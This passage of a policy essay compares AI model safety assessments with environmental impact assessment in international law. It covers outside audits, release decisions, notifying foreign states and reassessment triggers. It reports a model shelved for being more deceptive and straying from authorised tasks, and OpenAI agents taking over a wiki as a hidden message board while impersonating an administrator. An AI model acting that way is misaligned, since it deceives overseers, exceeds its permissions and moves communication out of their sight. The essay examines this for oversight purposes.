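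Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot looks much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme but thought it fell short of Altman's promise. By early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, was complaining that OpenAI had reduced the assignment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*.

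OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's final report, but it agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the limits it worked under. This right is valuable because readers who know that the assessors saw only part of the training can give their conclusion less weight. A similar note on China's reef studies would have helped the tribunal in the South China Sea case.

All of these agreements are voluntary, and each company chose its own examiners. A government that wanted to meet its duty of diligence would need to set the assessment's scope itself, or at least approve it.

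### A model that failed its tests

Assessments are worth doing only if they sometimes change a decision. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards for alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

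This is roughly what an environmental assessment is supposed to achieve and often doesn't. OpenAI ran the tests before the release and gave up a planned product because of them. Outsiders still can't tell how far the model fell short, because the company both ran the tests and set the standard. The decision also covered only release. OpenAI had already trained the model by then, so any risk from training or internal use had already passed.

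### Telling other states

Suppose the assessment finds that the hypothetical model is very good at finding unknown flaws in the software that runs water-treatment plants. Operators abroad could fix many of those flaws if they were told about them a few weeks before the model's release. Such a warning would serve much the same purpose as the one Albania should have given to ships in the Corfu Channel.

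The state of origin would have to be careful about what it sent, because a complete list of the software flaws would help attackers. It could give every government a summary of the type of risk, the planned safeguards and the release date, and send the technical details only to the software's makers and national cybersecurity agencies.

Consultation would then mostly be about how long to delay the release. The company might want to release the model in two weeks, while a foreign agency might ask for eight because its country's water companies are slow to install updates. The agency would have no veto, but the state of origin would have to consider its request in good faith. The limited preview of GPT-5.6 shows that a company can hold back a release for this kind of reason. However, that preview was for one government's benefit, and a customary duty would be owed to other governments too.

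### What should trigger a new assessment?

It is still an open question how much the Orion mill could change before it needed a second assessment. The same question would come up every few weeks for an AI model. A workable rule is that the company should test again whenever a change could alter the last assessment's conclusion.

New tools are the clearest example of a change that can make a model more dangerous. A model that can only describe a cyberattack may be able to carry one out once it has a browser and permission to run code, even though its parameters are the same. Fine-tuning can also increase the danger by adding abilities or weakening safeguards. The amount of computing power used for fine-tuning is a poor guide to the risk, since a short round of training on the wrong examples can do more damage than a long one on harmless text. If customers can fine-tune the model themselves,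 the company should test what happens when they do it badly or maliciously.

An incident should also trigger a new assessment, even if it involved a similar model at another company, because it is evidence that the old assessment was wrong. This only works if companies report incidents. In one case Moody describes, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while solving tasks, at one point imitating an administrator's username with a Cyrillic letter. OpenAI had apparently known about this for many months before it became public.

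Safeguards need checking even when nothing seems to have changed. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a *classifier* (an automatic filter) for chemical and biological risks. An assessment that relied on the filter would have been wrong during that time. The company should therefore test its safeguards on a fixed schedule, just as CARU's committee samples the mill's waste water whether or not anyone has complained.

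Most of this is impossible once a company has published a model's weights, because it cannot see who is using the model or what they have added to it. The company can still follow public reports and warn people, but the "continuous monitoring" that the Court required in *Pulp Mills* depends on an operator who can still control the plant.

### Where the analogy fails

Argentina was well placed to enforce the duty because it knew it was at risk, had scientists on the opposite bank of the river and cared enough to go to court. An AI model sold worldwide poses a small risk to nearly every country, and no government has Argentina's reasons to spend years on one company's product. The climate opinion partly solves the legal problem, because any state may object to a breach of a duty owed to all, but the Court was discussing greenhouse gases. States would also still have to pay for their own scientists.

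Secrecy is a greater obstacle to assessing an AI model than it was to assessing Uruguay's mill. Uruguay could withhold its documents, but anyone in Argentina could sample the mill's waste water as it flowed past. Outsiders can test an AI model only after its release, and by then the company may be using a stronger one. Mowshowitz observes that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that its underlying rate of progress has not changed, but he thinks that argument fails once the internal models are included.

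New models also arrive faster than assessors can work. METR reviewed the models that Anthropic had on 15 July and published its review 16 weeks later, on 5 November. By then, Anthropic had already issued a safety report on a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. An environmental ministry can spend a year assessing a dam because the dam will stand for a century. For AI, the more promising approach is to use "general procedures" that cover a whole class of activities, as the Court allowed for greenhouse gases. A state could assess a company's entire programme once a year, including its security and its testing methods, and require a shorter supplement for each model. That would be quicker, but a supplement might miss an ability that appeared suddenly.

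The most awkward difference is that nobody has agreed how to measure the harm. In *Pulp Mills*, the Court could rely on CARU's limits in milligrams per litre, but AI has no such limits. Anthropic raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, and METR thought "low" was right for the research risk. Neither word corresponds to an agreed probability or number of deaths. A government could ask how much a model improves an amateur's chance of making a pathogen, and trials with volunteers might produce a number. It would still have to decide, without any international standard, whether an increase from one chance in 10,000 to one in 1,000 was significant.
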